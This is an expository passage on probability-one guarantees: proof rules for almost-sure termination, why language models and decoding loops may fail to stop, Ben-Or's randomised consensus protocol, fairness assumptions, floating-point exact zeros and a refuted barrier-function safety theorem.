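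The 2018 rule removes the upper bound. It requires a non-negative function V that reaches zero only when the loop stops and whose expected value never rises. From a state with value v, V must also fall by at least d(v) with probability at least p(v). The functions d and p must be positive and must not increase with v. This last condition prevents a run from approaching zero in ever smaller steps without reaching it. For the random walk, V can be the distance from zero, with d = 1 and p = 1/2.

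The proof that the rule is correct starts with an arbitrary ceiling H. While V is between 0 and H, each iteration lowers it by at least d(H) with probability at least p(H). So with probability one, either V rises above H or enough falls occur in a row to end the loop. Since the expected value of V never rises above its starting value V₀, the probability of passing H is at most V₀/H, and the loop stops with probability at least 1 − V₀/H. For a walk that starts at 1, the probability of getting above 1,000 before reaching zero is at most 1 in 1,000. Because H can be as large as we like, the loop stops with probability one. The proof gives no bound on the running time, and no finite bound is possible for the random walk.

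A rule can be correct and still fail to cover every program that stops almost surely. McIver and colleagues knew from classical results that a suitable V exists for the random walk in two dimensions, but they could not write one down. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, give an explicit proof for this walk, and a rule that covers all almost-surely terminating programs in their setting. (In three or more dimensions there is nothing to prove, since the walk can wander off forever with positive probability.)

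The rule uses two functions, V and U. V is a supermartingale, so its expected value never rises, and it tracks how likely the run is to stray far away. U measures the distance to termination and ensures that some finite path to it always exists. Further conditions connect the two, so that a run almost surely either terminates or leaves any region where V is bounded.

To show that a suitable V always exists, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana number the states a program can reach. If the program stops almost surely, the probability that a run ever visits a state numbered above n goes to zero as n grows. They choose cut-offs n₁, n₂, … so that the probabilities of visiting a state numbered above each cut-off have a finite sum from every starting state, and they use this sum as V. The same techniques show that the 2018 rule is also complete, though its inventors had believed it was not.

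The completeness is "relative" because the user still has to prove facts of arithmetic, and no proof system can prove all of them. The result also gives no method for finding V and U. It covers only programs whose random choices are discrete, like coin tosses, not those that draw from a continuous distribution.

Researchers have since extended supermartingale certificates beyond termination to properties built from "always" and "eventually". They build these properties from Streett conditions, each of which names two sets of states and requires a run to visit the first only finitely often or the second infinitely often. For example, if the first set contains the states where a request arrives and the second contains those where the queue is empty, the agent must keep clearing its queue for as long as requests keep coming. In a certificate for a Streett condition, V falls on average at every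 visit to the first set, may rise at visits to the second, and does not rise on average elsewhere. If a run stopped visiting the second set, V could not keep falling, so visits to the first set would almost surely stop too.

Tools that search for certificates usually consider only simple functions, such as polynomials, and the requirement that V never be negative excludes many of them. Takisaka and colleagues prove that one can relax this requirement for polynomial certificates if the program being verified draws its random values from a fixed, finite list of distributions with bounded range. The counterexample with the growing jumps doesn't meet this condition, because its probabilities change from one iteration to the next. On 170 synthetic test programs, the relaxed method verified a share 20.0 to 23.5 percentage points higher than a method that keeps the requirement.

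### How hard the question is

The graph algorithm of the previous section decides whether a finite chain stops almost surely. No algorithm can decide this for all programs with unbounded variables, and the problem is harder than the halting problem. An ordinary program halts if there is some n such that it has stopped after n steps. A probabilistic program stops almost surely if for every ε > 0 there is some n such that it has stopped after n steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The extra "for every" puts the problem one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy (it is Π⁰₂-complete), so even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide it.

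Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that positive almost-sure termination is far harder than almost-sure termination. It is Π¹₁-complete, which places it above every level reachable by adding "for every number" and "there is a number" clauses. The difficulty arises because the expected time must be finite for every scheduler, and each scheduler is an infinite list of decisions. Bounded termination avoids this and is about as hard as almost-sure termination.

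The job with the quadrupling workload shows why the usual proofs do not carry over. A ranking supermartingale that falls by at least one per step would have to give the starting state a number at least as large as the expected time under every scheduler. These expected times include 2ᵏ for every k, so no real number is large enough. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's proof rule for positive termination therefore ranks states with infinite ordinals, which come after all the counting numbers.

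### When a language model stops

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it draws a special end symbol. Let qₜ be the probability that it draws this symbol at step t, given that it has not done so before. The probability that the model is still writing after n steps is the product (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

Suppose that qₜ = 1/(t + 1). The factors 1 − qₜ are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Most of their product cancels, so the probability that the text is still going after n steps is 1/(n + 1). This goes to zero, so the text ends with probability one. The expected length is the sum of these probabilities over all n ≥ 0, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and this sum is infinite.

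Suppose instead that qₜ = 1/(t + 1)². Each factor 1 − 1/(t + 1)² equals t(t + 2)/(t + 1)², and the product of the first n factors is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)). This is the same formula as for the retry agent that sends less and less often, and its limit is 1/2. The text therefore has probability 1/2 of never ending, even though it could have ended at every step.

In general, if no qₜ equals one, the text ends with probability one exactly when the sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … is infinite. Since 1 − q ≤ e⁻ᑫ, the product of the terms 1 − qₜ is at most e raised to minus the sum of the qₜ, so it is zero when the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the qₜ after some step add up to less than 1/2. The text reaches that step with positive probability, and from there it ends with probability less than 1/2.

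This summability test is closely related to the Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the probabilities of a list of events have a finite sum, then almost surely only finitely many of them occur. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then almost surely infinitely many occur.

In a real model, the chance of stopping depends on the text so far. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) therefore prove the test using the average chance of stopping at step t over all texts that are still going. They also give a version that is easier to use, in which the text ends almost surely if the chance of stopping at step t is at least f(t) after every possible text and the f(t) have an infinite sum. They call a model "tight" if its text ends almost surely.

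Tightness depends on the architecture:

- Finite-state models, which include the older models that look only at the last few words, are tight exactly when a path to the end symbol always remains open, as for any finite chain. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, describe one that is not, a coin that repeats heads forever if its first toss is heads. Half of the probability then goes to an endless sequence.
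- Recurrent networks, which update an internal state after each token, are tight if that state stays within fixed bounds. Otherwise they may not be. Du and colleagues construct a small network whose stopping chance is exactly 1/(t + 1), and another whose stopping chance shrinks exponentially and which ends with a probability of only about 0.702.
- Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, are always tight if they have a fixed number of layers and compute their probabilities with the usual softmax function.

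The proof for transformers starts from the finite vocabulary, which confines the input vectors to a bounded region. Each layer maps a bounded region into another one, however long the text is, so the final vectors are also bounded. Softmax therefore gives the end symbol a probability of at least some constant δ > 0 after every text. The probability that generation continues past n steps is then at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, and the expected length is at most 1/δ.

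Softmax also gives every other token a positive probability, so the model can always continue. Endless texts are therefore possible but have probability zero, which makes termination almost sure but not sure. The theorem gives no estimate of δ. If δ were 10⁻¹², the bound on the expected length would be a trillion tokens.

### What decoding changes

The theorem applies to a model that draws each token from its full distribution, but software often drops unlikely tokens first. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

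*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) shows that all of these can turn a model that stops almost surely into one that almost surely never stops. Its example is a network that always gives the end symbol a positive probability but always ranks it last, so any rule that drops at least the last-ranked token removes the end symbol at every step. Du and colleagues give a simpler example, a model that after the letter "a" writes another "a" with probability 0.7, a "b" with 0.2 and the end symbol with 0.1. This model is tight, but greedy decoding writes "a" forever.

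Welleck and colleagues also propose to fix this by keeping the end symbol among the candidates whatever its rank. Its probability is then at least as high as in the model, so the lower bound δ still applies.

In practice, runs that fail to end usually get stuck repeating themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) finds that severe looping, which had become rarer as models improved, has returned with models that reason at length before they answer. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) examine what happens once a model has begun to repeat itself. The text is fully determined as long as the loop continues, so the probability of each further repetition can be computed, and the product of these probabilities is the probability that the loop continues. The summability test applies again, with "leaves the loop" in place of "draws the end symbol".

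If the model samples from its full distribution, it can leave the loop at any token. Under top-p sampling with a threshold above 1/2, the software drops every alternative to the loop's next token when that token's probability reaches the threshold, so the model cannot leave at that point. If this happens at every token of the repeated passage, the loop is locked. Chen and Wang fed eleven open models 150 passages, each repeated up to 200 times. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten repetitions measured, compared with none without truncation.

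Within a limited number of tokens, though, this difference may hardly show. Chen and Wang had two models generate 360 structured texts each, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. They varied the truncation and the temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens more dominant when it is low. The table gives the number of texts that looped until the limit:

| Sampling | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
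|---|---|---|
| Recommended truncation, temperature 0.6 | 59 | 54 |
| No truncation, temperature 0.6 | 53 | 40 |
| No truncation, temperature 1 | 24 | 0 |

Without truncation, the theorem on transformers guarantees that a run ends with probability one at either temperature. Removing the truncation restored this guarantee but prevented few of the loops, while raising the temperature prevented many more without changing the guarantee.

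A repetition penalty that keeps growing with each repetition eventually forces the model out of a locked loop, whereas one with an upper limit only raises the probability at which the loop locks. Chen and Wang added a growing penalty to a widely used one that is limited on certain loops. On five models, the number of texts that looped until the length limit fell from 150 to 0 out of 1,800. A model that leaves a loop may still not finish, because it may go on to write something else or start another loop.

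### Step limits

Developers usually deal with this by limiting the number of tokens or steps. Every run then ends, without even probability-zero exceptions, but it remains open how many runs end before the task is done. Unless the process always finishes within the limit, there is a positive probability that a run will be cut off before it finishes.

How high the limit has to be depends on how fast the unfinished share shrinks:

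| Process | Stops with probability one? | Expected time | Unfinished after 10,000 steps | Limit that leaves 1 run in a million unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chance 1/1,000 at every step | yes | 1,000 steps | about 1 in 22,000 | about 13,800 steps |
| Stopping chance 1/(t + 1) at step t | yes | infinite | about 1 in 10,000 | about a million steps |
| Symmetric random walk from 1 | yes | infinite | 0.8% | about 640 billion steps |
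| Stopping chance 1/(t + 1)² at step t | no | infinite | 50% | none |

A process with an infinite expected time can still have a workable limit. A process with stopping chance 1/(t + 1) needs a limit about 70 times as high as one with a constant chance of 1/1,000. For the random walk, the required limit is too high for most purposes.

One way to handle a run that reaches its limit is to count it as a failure. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), which tested whether separate copies of a language model can coordinate, gave the sending model 2,500 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined, and counted the trial as a failure if the answer was incomplete by then. In preliminary trials without a limit, successful attempts had almost always ended well before that point, and attempts that ran longer were consistently stuck in a reasoning loop. The experimenters based the limit on these run lengths but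 did not test other values.

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a softer limit. On a non-trivial share of prompts, two small Qwen models reasoned indefinitely without reaching an answer. The evaluators gave every reasoning model a budget of 32,000 tokens, which the report calls "generous but arbitrary". A run that reaches this limit can still produce an answer, because the software then forces the model to stop reasoning and give one.

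For an agent that acts on the world, it also matters when the limit stops it. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new system, and it deletes each batch from the old system before writing it to the new one. If the limit stops the agent between these steps, the batch is lost, whereas without a limit the agent would have written it a moment later. A task that might only have taken too long now violates "no customer record is ever lost". To prevent this, the developer can have the agent write each batch before deleting it, or let the limit take effect only between batches. The second option needs a further guarantee, because the agent could get stuck within a batch and the limit would never apply.

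## When a probability-zero failure may be ignored

When the failing runs of a system have a total probability of zero, designers often ignore them. The argument for doing so needs four premises:

1. The choices in the model are really random, and the model is right about which outcomes have probability zero.
2. Nobody who can influence the run can predict the random choices or steer them.
3. The probabilities in the model fit the arithmetic of the machine.
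4. Runs that resemble a failing run are harmless.

If any of the first three is false, the failure may have a positive probability. If only the fourth is false, the probability is zero, but the system can still do harm in runs that satisfy the specification.

### Where the randomness comes from

The retry agent's endless string of errors has probability zero only if every try has an independent chance of success. The guarantee therefore assumes that a permanent fault has a probability of exactly zero. Suppose instead that in one deployment out of 1,000 the agent's password has expired, so that every try fails. The endless string then has a probability of 1/1,000, and 20 errors in a row raise the probability that the password has expired from 0.1% to 99.9%.

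The first premise is easier to defend if the system generates its own randomness. Aspnes's *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* surveys algorithms that computers use to reach agreement. Some rely on random timing in the network. These can be very simple, but their assumptions about the world may be wrong. In others, each computer generates its own random numbers.

These algorithms solve the consensus problem, in which several processes (programs on separate computers) each start with a 0 or a 1 and then decide on a value. No two processes may decide differently, the value must be one that some process started with, and every process that does not crash must eventually decide. Messages can take arbitrarily long, so a process cannot tell whether another has crashed or is just slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can meet all these requirements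 if even one process may crash.

Ben-Or, in *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (1983), got round this result with a protocol that uses coin tosses. It works for N processes of which at most t crash, where t is less than N/2. Each process takes its starting value as its preference and then repeats the following round:

1. Send your preference to all processes, and wait until N − t preferences have arrived.
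2. If more than N/2 processes prefer the same value, propose that value to everyone. Otherwise send everyone a "?".
3. Wait until N − t of these second messages have arrived. If more than t of them propose a value v, decide v. If at least one does, adopt v as your preference. If none does, toss a fair coin to choose your preference.

No two processes decide differently in any run. Any two majorities overlap, so all proposals in a round are for the same value. If one process decides v, more than t processes have proposed v. Every other process misses at most t of the second messages, so it sees at least one proposal for v and adopts v. In the next round all preferences are v, and every process that is still running decides v.

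Termination, on the other hand, only has probability one. Suppose three processes, one of which may crash, prefer 0, 0 and 1. Each waits for two preferences, and the messages may arrive so that each process receives one 0 and one 1. No process then proposes a value, so all three toss coins. The three coins agree with probability 1/4, and otherwise the same thing can happen again. The run can therefore go on forever, but the probability that the coins fail to agree n rounds in a row is only (3/4)ⁿ.

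*The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2012) gave the first full proof that the protocol terminates with probability one for every t below N/2, whatever the order of the messages. It shows that in every pair of rounds, some outcome of the coin tosses gives all processes the same preference. A pair of rounds contains at most 2N tosses, so this outcome has probability at least 2⁻²ᴺ. The probability that it never occurs in m pairs of rounds is at most (1 − 2⁻²ᴺ)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows. With ten processes, 2⁻²ᴺ is about one in a million, so the proof allows for a very long wait. Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with N, but stays constant if t grows no faster than √N.

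No protocol can eliminate the endless runs. As Aspnes explains, if a randomised protocol terminated on every run, replacing each coin toss with a fixed value would give a deterministic protocol that solves the problem, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved impossible. The impossibility result also applies to a program whose random-number generator always starts from the same seed, because its coin tosses are in effect fixed.

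### What an attacker may know

Ben-Or's guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the order in which processes act and messages arrive. The attacker can read every message and every process's memory, including the results of past coin tosses, and can crash up to t processes. However, the attacker must eventually deliver every message sent to the processes that have not crashed, and cannot foresee future tosses.

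The guarantee can disappear if the attacker foresees the random choices. In the left-or-right game, a thrower who chooses between two windows at random eventually hits the opponent with probability one. If the thrower uses a random-number generator and the opponent knows its seed, the opponent can stand behind the other window every time, reducing the thrower's probability of success to zero.

An attacker who cannot predict anything may still exploit coins that depend on each other. Aguilera and Toueg prove that if all processes that toss in a given round of Ben-Or's protocol see the same coin, and at least a third but fewer than half of the processes may crash, an attacker can prevent a decision forever with probability at least 1/2. This is true even though the shared coin gives those processes the same value, which seems like it should make the protocol finish sooner.

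With three processes, the attack can work as follows. A and B have started a new round with opposite preferences, while C is still finishing the previous round. A and B each see one 0 and one 1, so neither proposes a value. A then tosses the shared coin, and the attacker holds back B's next messages. Suppose the coin shows 0. C will join the round with either the value that a process proposed in the previous round or the value of that round's coin, depending on which messages it receives. These two values differ, so the attacker can make C join with a 1 by choosing which messages reach it. This creates a majority for 1, so C proposes it. B receives this proposal and adopts 1, while A keeps the 0 from the coin. A and B start another round with opposite preferences, C is behind again, and the attacker repeats the procedure.

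The attacker needs luck only on the first toss, to reach this position. If each process has its own coin, the attack eventually fails because C's toss can go against the attacker. Dependence between random choices can therefore turn a probability-zero failure into a likely one. This dependence also matters when many copies of one agent run at once.

Aspnes points out that an attacker who sees everything may be too pessimistic a model of ordinary faults and delays. Faster protocols exist for weaker attackers, such as those who cannot read messages. Anyone who uses a protocol that assumes messages are secret has to make sure that they are.

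### Fairness instead of probability

Engineers often don't know the probabilities in a system, or there may not be any. They can instead make a fairness assumption, which excludes certain infinite runs from consideration. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, distinguish two main forms. Both concern a task, such as "agent A takes the lock on a file":

- Weak fairness: if the task is possible at every moment from some point on, it happens infinitely often.
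- Strong fairness: if the task is possible infinitely often, it happens infinitely often.

Suppose agents A and B share a file, and B always takes the lock again soon after releasing it. The lock is available to A infinitely often but not continuously, because B holds it in between. A run in which A never gets the lock is therefore weakly fair but not strongly fair.

A proof that assumes fairness does not cover unfair runs, and van Glabbeek and Höfner warn that ordinary implementations tend not to be fair. For example, if the lock goes to whichever agent asks first and B is always faster, A may wait forever.

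A finite Markov chain reaches a goal with probability one exactly when every run that is strongly fair to each transition reaches it. The run in which the retry agent fails forever is unfair, because success is possible at every step but never happens.

Topology provides another way to say that almost all runs satisfy a specification. *Simple strategies for Banach-Mazur games and fairly correct systems* (Brihaye and Menet, 2013) describes it with a game in which two players build an infinite run by taking turns adding finite pieces. A set of runs is topologically large if the second player can always force the finished run to be in it. For example, the infinite sequences of coin tosses that contain at least one head form a large set, because the second player can add a head.

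Varacca and Völzer proved in 2006 that an ω-regular property on a finite graph is large exactly when it has probability one. The ω-regular properties include the usual combinations of "always" and "eventually". Other properties can be large but have probability zero. Brihaye and Menet's example, slightly simplified, uses an endless random string of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely. The string has the property if it can be cut into pieces that each consist of a word followed by its reverse, such as "abccba".

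The second player wins by always adding the reverse of what the first player has just written, so the property is large. Let P be its probability. A string with the property begins with a word of some length n followed by its reverse, and the rest of the string has the property too. For each n, a string begins this way with probability 3⁻ⁿ, so P is at most (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …)·P = P/2, which means P = 0.

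On infinite graphs, a set of runs can be large without having probability one, even for an "eventually" property. Suppose a backlog starts with one task and, at each step, grows by one task with probability 3/4 and otherwise shrinks by one. It reaches zero with probability only 1/3. Yet the runs that reach zero form a large set, because the second player can always extend a run with enough completed tasks to clear the backlog.

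Continuous states make fairness harder to define. If a disturbance can take any value in an interval, each particular next state usually has probability zero, so one cannot require the system to visit every possible state infinitely often. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems*, therefore propose a definition that uses small balls instead of single states. A run is fair if it infinitely often visits every ball that lies entirely within reach infinitely often. (It is enough to consider balls whose centres and radii are rational numbers, of which there are only countably many.)

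Almost every run is fair if each step adds an independent disturbance from a bounded set and the disturbance has a positive density almost everywhere on this set. A property that holds on all fair runs therefore holds with probability one. To use this result, an engineer needs to know which disturbances are possible, but not how likely they are.

The converse is false, as one of their examples shows. A vehicle starts at position 0, and each step moves it by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.5, with all values equally likely. It moves forward by 0.2 on average, so with probability one it reaches the target zone between 0.5 and 2, which is too wide to jump over. But it could move back by 0.1 at every step and never reach the zone. This run is fair, because every ball eventually falls out of reach for good. As with the backlog, reaching the target depends on the probabilities, and assuming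 fairness is not enough.

### Exact zeros on a computer

Philosophers often use the example of an infinitely fine dart to show that events with probability zero can happen. The dart hits some point on the board, although each point has probability zero. A computer can represent only finitely many of these points, so a point with probability zero in the mathematical model may have positive probability in the program.

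Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, found an example in the training of neural networks. Many networks use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), whose slope is 0 for negative x, 1 for positive x and undefined at x = 0. Training requires a slope there too, so the software fills in a value, usually 0. Bertoin and colleagues present a theorem stating that, with probability one, this choice has no effect on training if the starting weights and the step size are random real numbers.

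To test this, they trained two copies of a network to recognise handwritten digits. Both copies had the same starting weights and saw the same data in the same order, but one set the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 and the other set it to 1. With 32-bit numbers, the copies stayed identical until step 65, when the input to one of the ReLUs was exactly zero and the weights diverged. With 64-bit numbers, the copies stayed identical through many passes over the data.

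Bertoin and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a smaller network and checked whether the choice of slope made a difference on any batch of data:

| Precision | Sets of weights affected by at least one batch | Affected combinations of weights and batch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% |
| 64 bits | none found | none found |

The problem is rare in any one batch, but training uses many batches. Higher precision makes an exact zero much rarer but still possible, because there are only finitely many 64-bit numbers. In practice, the usual slope of 0 gave the most stable training, while other values lowered accuracy and sometimes made training fail.

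A method for computing derivatives can be correct "almost everywhere" and still be wrong at every number a computer can represent, because those numbers form a set of measure zero within the real numbers. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, construct a program for which this happens.

The results for ordinary networks are more reassuring. If every neuron has its own adjustable offset, the software computes the correct slope wherever there is one. For a given input, the share of weight settings without a slope is at most the number of kinks in the network's functions divided by the number of values a machine number can take. For a network with a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, this bound is about 1 in 4,300. With 16-bit numbers it is above one and therefore useless. Training does not pick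 weights evenly from all possible settings, so the 32-bit figure is not the probability of reaching a setting without a slope.

Later studies of low-precision training have found more serious failures. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) examines a GPT-2 training run that suddenly broke down after several thousand steps. For each token, a transformer scores the tokens before it and turns the scores into weights. Before the final scaling, a token with the highest score has a weight of exactly 1. If the scores were real numbers from a continuous distribution, a tie for the highest score would normally have probability zero. But the 16-bit format BF16 has only 128 numbers from 1 up to 2, so ties are much more likely.

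When several weights were exactly 1 and the numbers they multiplied were mostly negative, the rounding errors tended to go in the same direction and added up over many steps until training failed. Computing this one product with 32-bit numbers prevented the failure. Changing the calculation only when there was a tie, in a way that would make no difference in exact arithmetic, also prevented it.

In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that starts with an event that is impossible in exact arithmetic. When a network chooses between several answers, the softmax function gives each answer a probability strictly below 1. But if the correct answer's score is more than about 16 above the others, a 32-bit calculation rounds its probability to exactly 1. The training signal for the correct answer then vanishes, while the signals for the wrong answers remain.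 In several small networks, this imbalance made internal values grow exponentially until the network suddenly did no better than random guessing. The problem disappeared when Liu and colleagues used 64-bit numbers only for computing the loss, the measure of error used in training.

Rounding also affects the theorem that transformers stop with probability one. Its proof requires softmax to give the end symbol a positive probability after every text. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to zero if the end symbol's score is more than about 104 below the highest score. In the standard 16-bit format, this happens at a difference of about 17.

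Suppose a program takes all its random numbers from one randomly chosen 64-bit seed and nothing else in the run is random. It then has at most 2⁶⁴ different runs, and each possible run has a probability of at least 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 quintillion. So no failure that can occur, including an endless run, has probability zero.

### Runs close to the failing one

In a discrete model, every finite beginning of a possible run has positive probability, so the system may follow a probability-zero failing run for any given number of steps. The retry agent, for example, could take a century to succeed and still satisfy "eventually succeeds", but that would be too late for its user.

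Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, studies this problem for decisions that depend on a continuous quantity. The name refers to a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, the donkey starts at x, and it stays put if it starts at either bale. Its position at any later time t depends continuously on x, so for some starting points it must still be between the bales at time t. By continuity again, these points include a whole interval. This holds for any t, so no deadline is long enough to rule out starvation. Lamport concludes that nothing can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time.

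A simple model shows how the delays arise. Suppose the donkey's distance from the midpoint grows by a factor of e every second until it reaches a bale. If it starts exactly at the midpoint, it stays there forever. If it starts a distance d from it, it needs ln(1/(2d)) seconds, which increases without limit as d approaches zero. If the starting point is chosen uniformly at random between the bales, the donkey has probability zero of starting at the midpoint, but probability e⁻ᵗ of not having reached a bale after t seconds.

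Computers have the same problem when a signal from another device can arrive at any moment and a circuit must decide whether it has come in time for the current instruction. If the timing is very close, the circuit can get stuck at a voltage halfway between those for 0 and 1, which some components may treat as a 0 and others as a 1. Lamport thinks that some early computer systems probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. Engineers solved the problem by giving the circuit more time, since the probability of indecision falls exponentially. The table applies the donkey model to a circuit that makes a million such decisions per second, with time measured in units in which the imbalance grows by a factor of e:

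| Time allowed | Probability of no decision | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1 in 22,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| 20 units | 1 in 485 million | 8 minutes |
| 30 units | 1 in 11 trillion | 124 days |
| 40 units | 1 in 235 quadrillion | 7,500 years |

These failures all come from inputs close to the perfectly balanced one, which itself contributes nothing because its probability is zero. An attacker could also search for such inputs. According to Lamport, a test circuit that searches for the point of indecision can delay a device for milliseconds when it would normally decide within a microsecond.

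A default rule such as "if you cannot decide, wait" does not help, because the donkey, or the driver of a car, then has to decide whether they are unable to decide, and the same argument applies to that decision. Random noise does not help either, because it can push a donkey that was about to decide back towards the balance point as easily as it can push one away from it.

A designer can change how much harm indecision does. In one of Lamport's examples, a driver at a railway crossing without a gate has to decide whether to cross before the train arrives. For some range of arrival times, the car is on the track when the train comes. Nobody knows whether real accidents happen this way. In another example, a driver has to pass a tree in the middle of the road on the left or the right. This driver can stop before choosing, so the car does not hit the tree even if the choice takes very long.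 Long runs of Ben-Or's protocol are similarly harmless if nobody is in a hurry, because the processes never reach different decisions, even when they decide late.

### When the argument holds

A designer can ignore a probability-zero failure under the following conditions:

- The system generates its own randomness, or there is good evidence that the environment is random in the way the proof assumes. In particular, nothing can permanently block an outcome that the proof relies on.
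- Anyone who might want the system to fail learns the random choices too late to exploit them, and choices that the proof treats as independent are independent in the implementation.
- The proof still works with the number formats and seeds that the program uses, or the designer has shown that the failures they introduce are rare enough to accept.
- A run that follows a failing run for a long time and then recovers does no serious harm.

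Ben-Or's protocol can meet these conditions if each process has its own physical source of random bits and no one needs the decision by a particular time. If there is a deadline, the designer instead has to calculate the probability of missing it.

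## Keeping a noisy physical system safe with probability one

In a discrete model, "always safe" has probability one only if every run is safe, because every finite beginning of a possible run has positive probability. Robots and cars have positions and speeds that vary continuously, so a finite beginning of one of their runs can have probability zero. Suppose a gust of wind leaves a drone between 0 and 1 metre from a wall, with all distances equally likely. The drone can touch the wall, but the probability of this is zero. "The drone never touches the wall" therefore holds almost surely but not surely, even though it is a safety property and a violation would show after one gust.

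Many noisy physical systems therefore allow at most an almost-sure guarantee. Such a guarantee is also easy to get wrong. A theorem published in 2020 stated that a simple condition was enough for one, and other researchers relied on the theorem before its author and two colleagues refuted it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns each state of a system a number that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If a robot must not hit a wall, h can be the robot's distance from the wall.

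The controller may let h fall, but only slowly when h is small. The usual condition, which *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) gives for systems without noise, is that the rate of change of h must be at least −γh for some positive constant γ. With γ = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 10 centimetres away at up to 10 centimetres per second. If the robot starts at distance h₀ and always approaches at the maximum allowed speed, its distance after t seconds is h₀e⁻ᵗ, which never reaches zero, so the guarantee is sure when there is no noise.

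Engineers often use the condition as a filter. An operator or another program proposes a command, and the filter replaces it with the nearest command that meets the condition. Finding that command is a small optimisation problem, which a robot can solve many times per second. The method in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025) runs about 1,000 times per second in simulations of underwater robots.

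### A theorem for noisy systems

Engineers often model noise as Brownian motion, a continuous random process W. Its change over t seconds is independent of the past and has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance t. The state x of the system then obeys the equation

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ(x) dW,

where f describes how the system moves by itself, u is the control, g is the effect of the control and σ is the strength of the noise. The average rate of change of h is

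μ = ∂h/∂x · (f + gu) + ½ tr(σᵀ (∂²h/∂x²) σ).

The first term is the rate without noise. The second term accounts for how noise shifts the average of a curved function. For example, noise raises the average of x² even if the average of x stays the same.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Clark (2020) replaced the rate of change of h with this average rate. The resulting "zero-barrier" condition requires μ ≥ −h wherever h is positive. Clark's theorem was that if the system starts in the safe region and the control always meets this condition, the system stays there for all time with probability one.

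*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with a one-line example. Let x be Brownian motion with no control, and let h = x, so the safe region is x ≥ 0. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h whenever h is positive. The condition therefore holds, but Brownian motion does not stay above zero.

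Suppose the motion starts at x = 1. The probability that it has left the safe region by time t follows from the reflection principle. Once a path has reached zero, it is equally likely to be above or below zero at time t. The probability that it has reached zero by then is therefore twice the probability that it is below zero at time t, which comes from the normal distribution:

| Time | Probability of having left the safe region |
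|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 99.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The probability of staying safe forever is thus zero, where the theorem put it at one.

The condition fails because it only restricts an average. If each path stops when it reaches zero, the average position stays at 1. By time 100, 92% of the paths have stopped at zero, and the other 8% are about 12.5 away from zero on average. Near the boundary, the noise also outweighs any moderate push. Over a time t, a steady push moves the system in proportion to t, while noise typically moves it in proportion to √t, which is much larger when t is small.

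The problem also occurs in systems with a controller. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, had already noticed that Clark's theorem contradicted another result, and they gave an example with a controller. Suppose a robot starts 1 metre from a wall and approaches it as fast as the condition allows, so μ = −h, with noise of strength 0.1. Without the noise, it would still be 5 centimetres from the wall after three seconds. With the noise, the probability that it has hit the wall is 48% after three seconds and 92% after five.

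### The flaw in the proof

Clark's proof compares h with a second process U that is unlikely to fall far below zero. If h never falls below U, then h is also unlikely to fall far below zero. To show that h never falls below U, the proof picks a level θ and divides time at the moments when h crosses θ. It then argues by induction that if h is at least U up to one crossing, the same is true up to the next.

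The induction covers every interval between crossings, but these intervals need not cover all of time. Similarly, proving a claim for the times from 0 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 3/4, from 3/4 to 7/8 and so on proves nothing about times after 1. Brownian motion is an extreme case because once it reaches the level θ, it then crosses that level infinitely often within any length of time, however short. So and colleagues show that all the later crossing times in the proof coincide, and the induction never gets past that moment.

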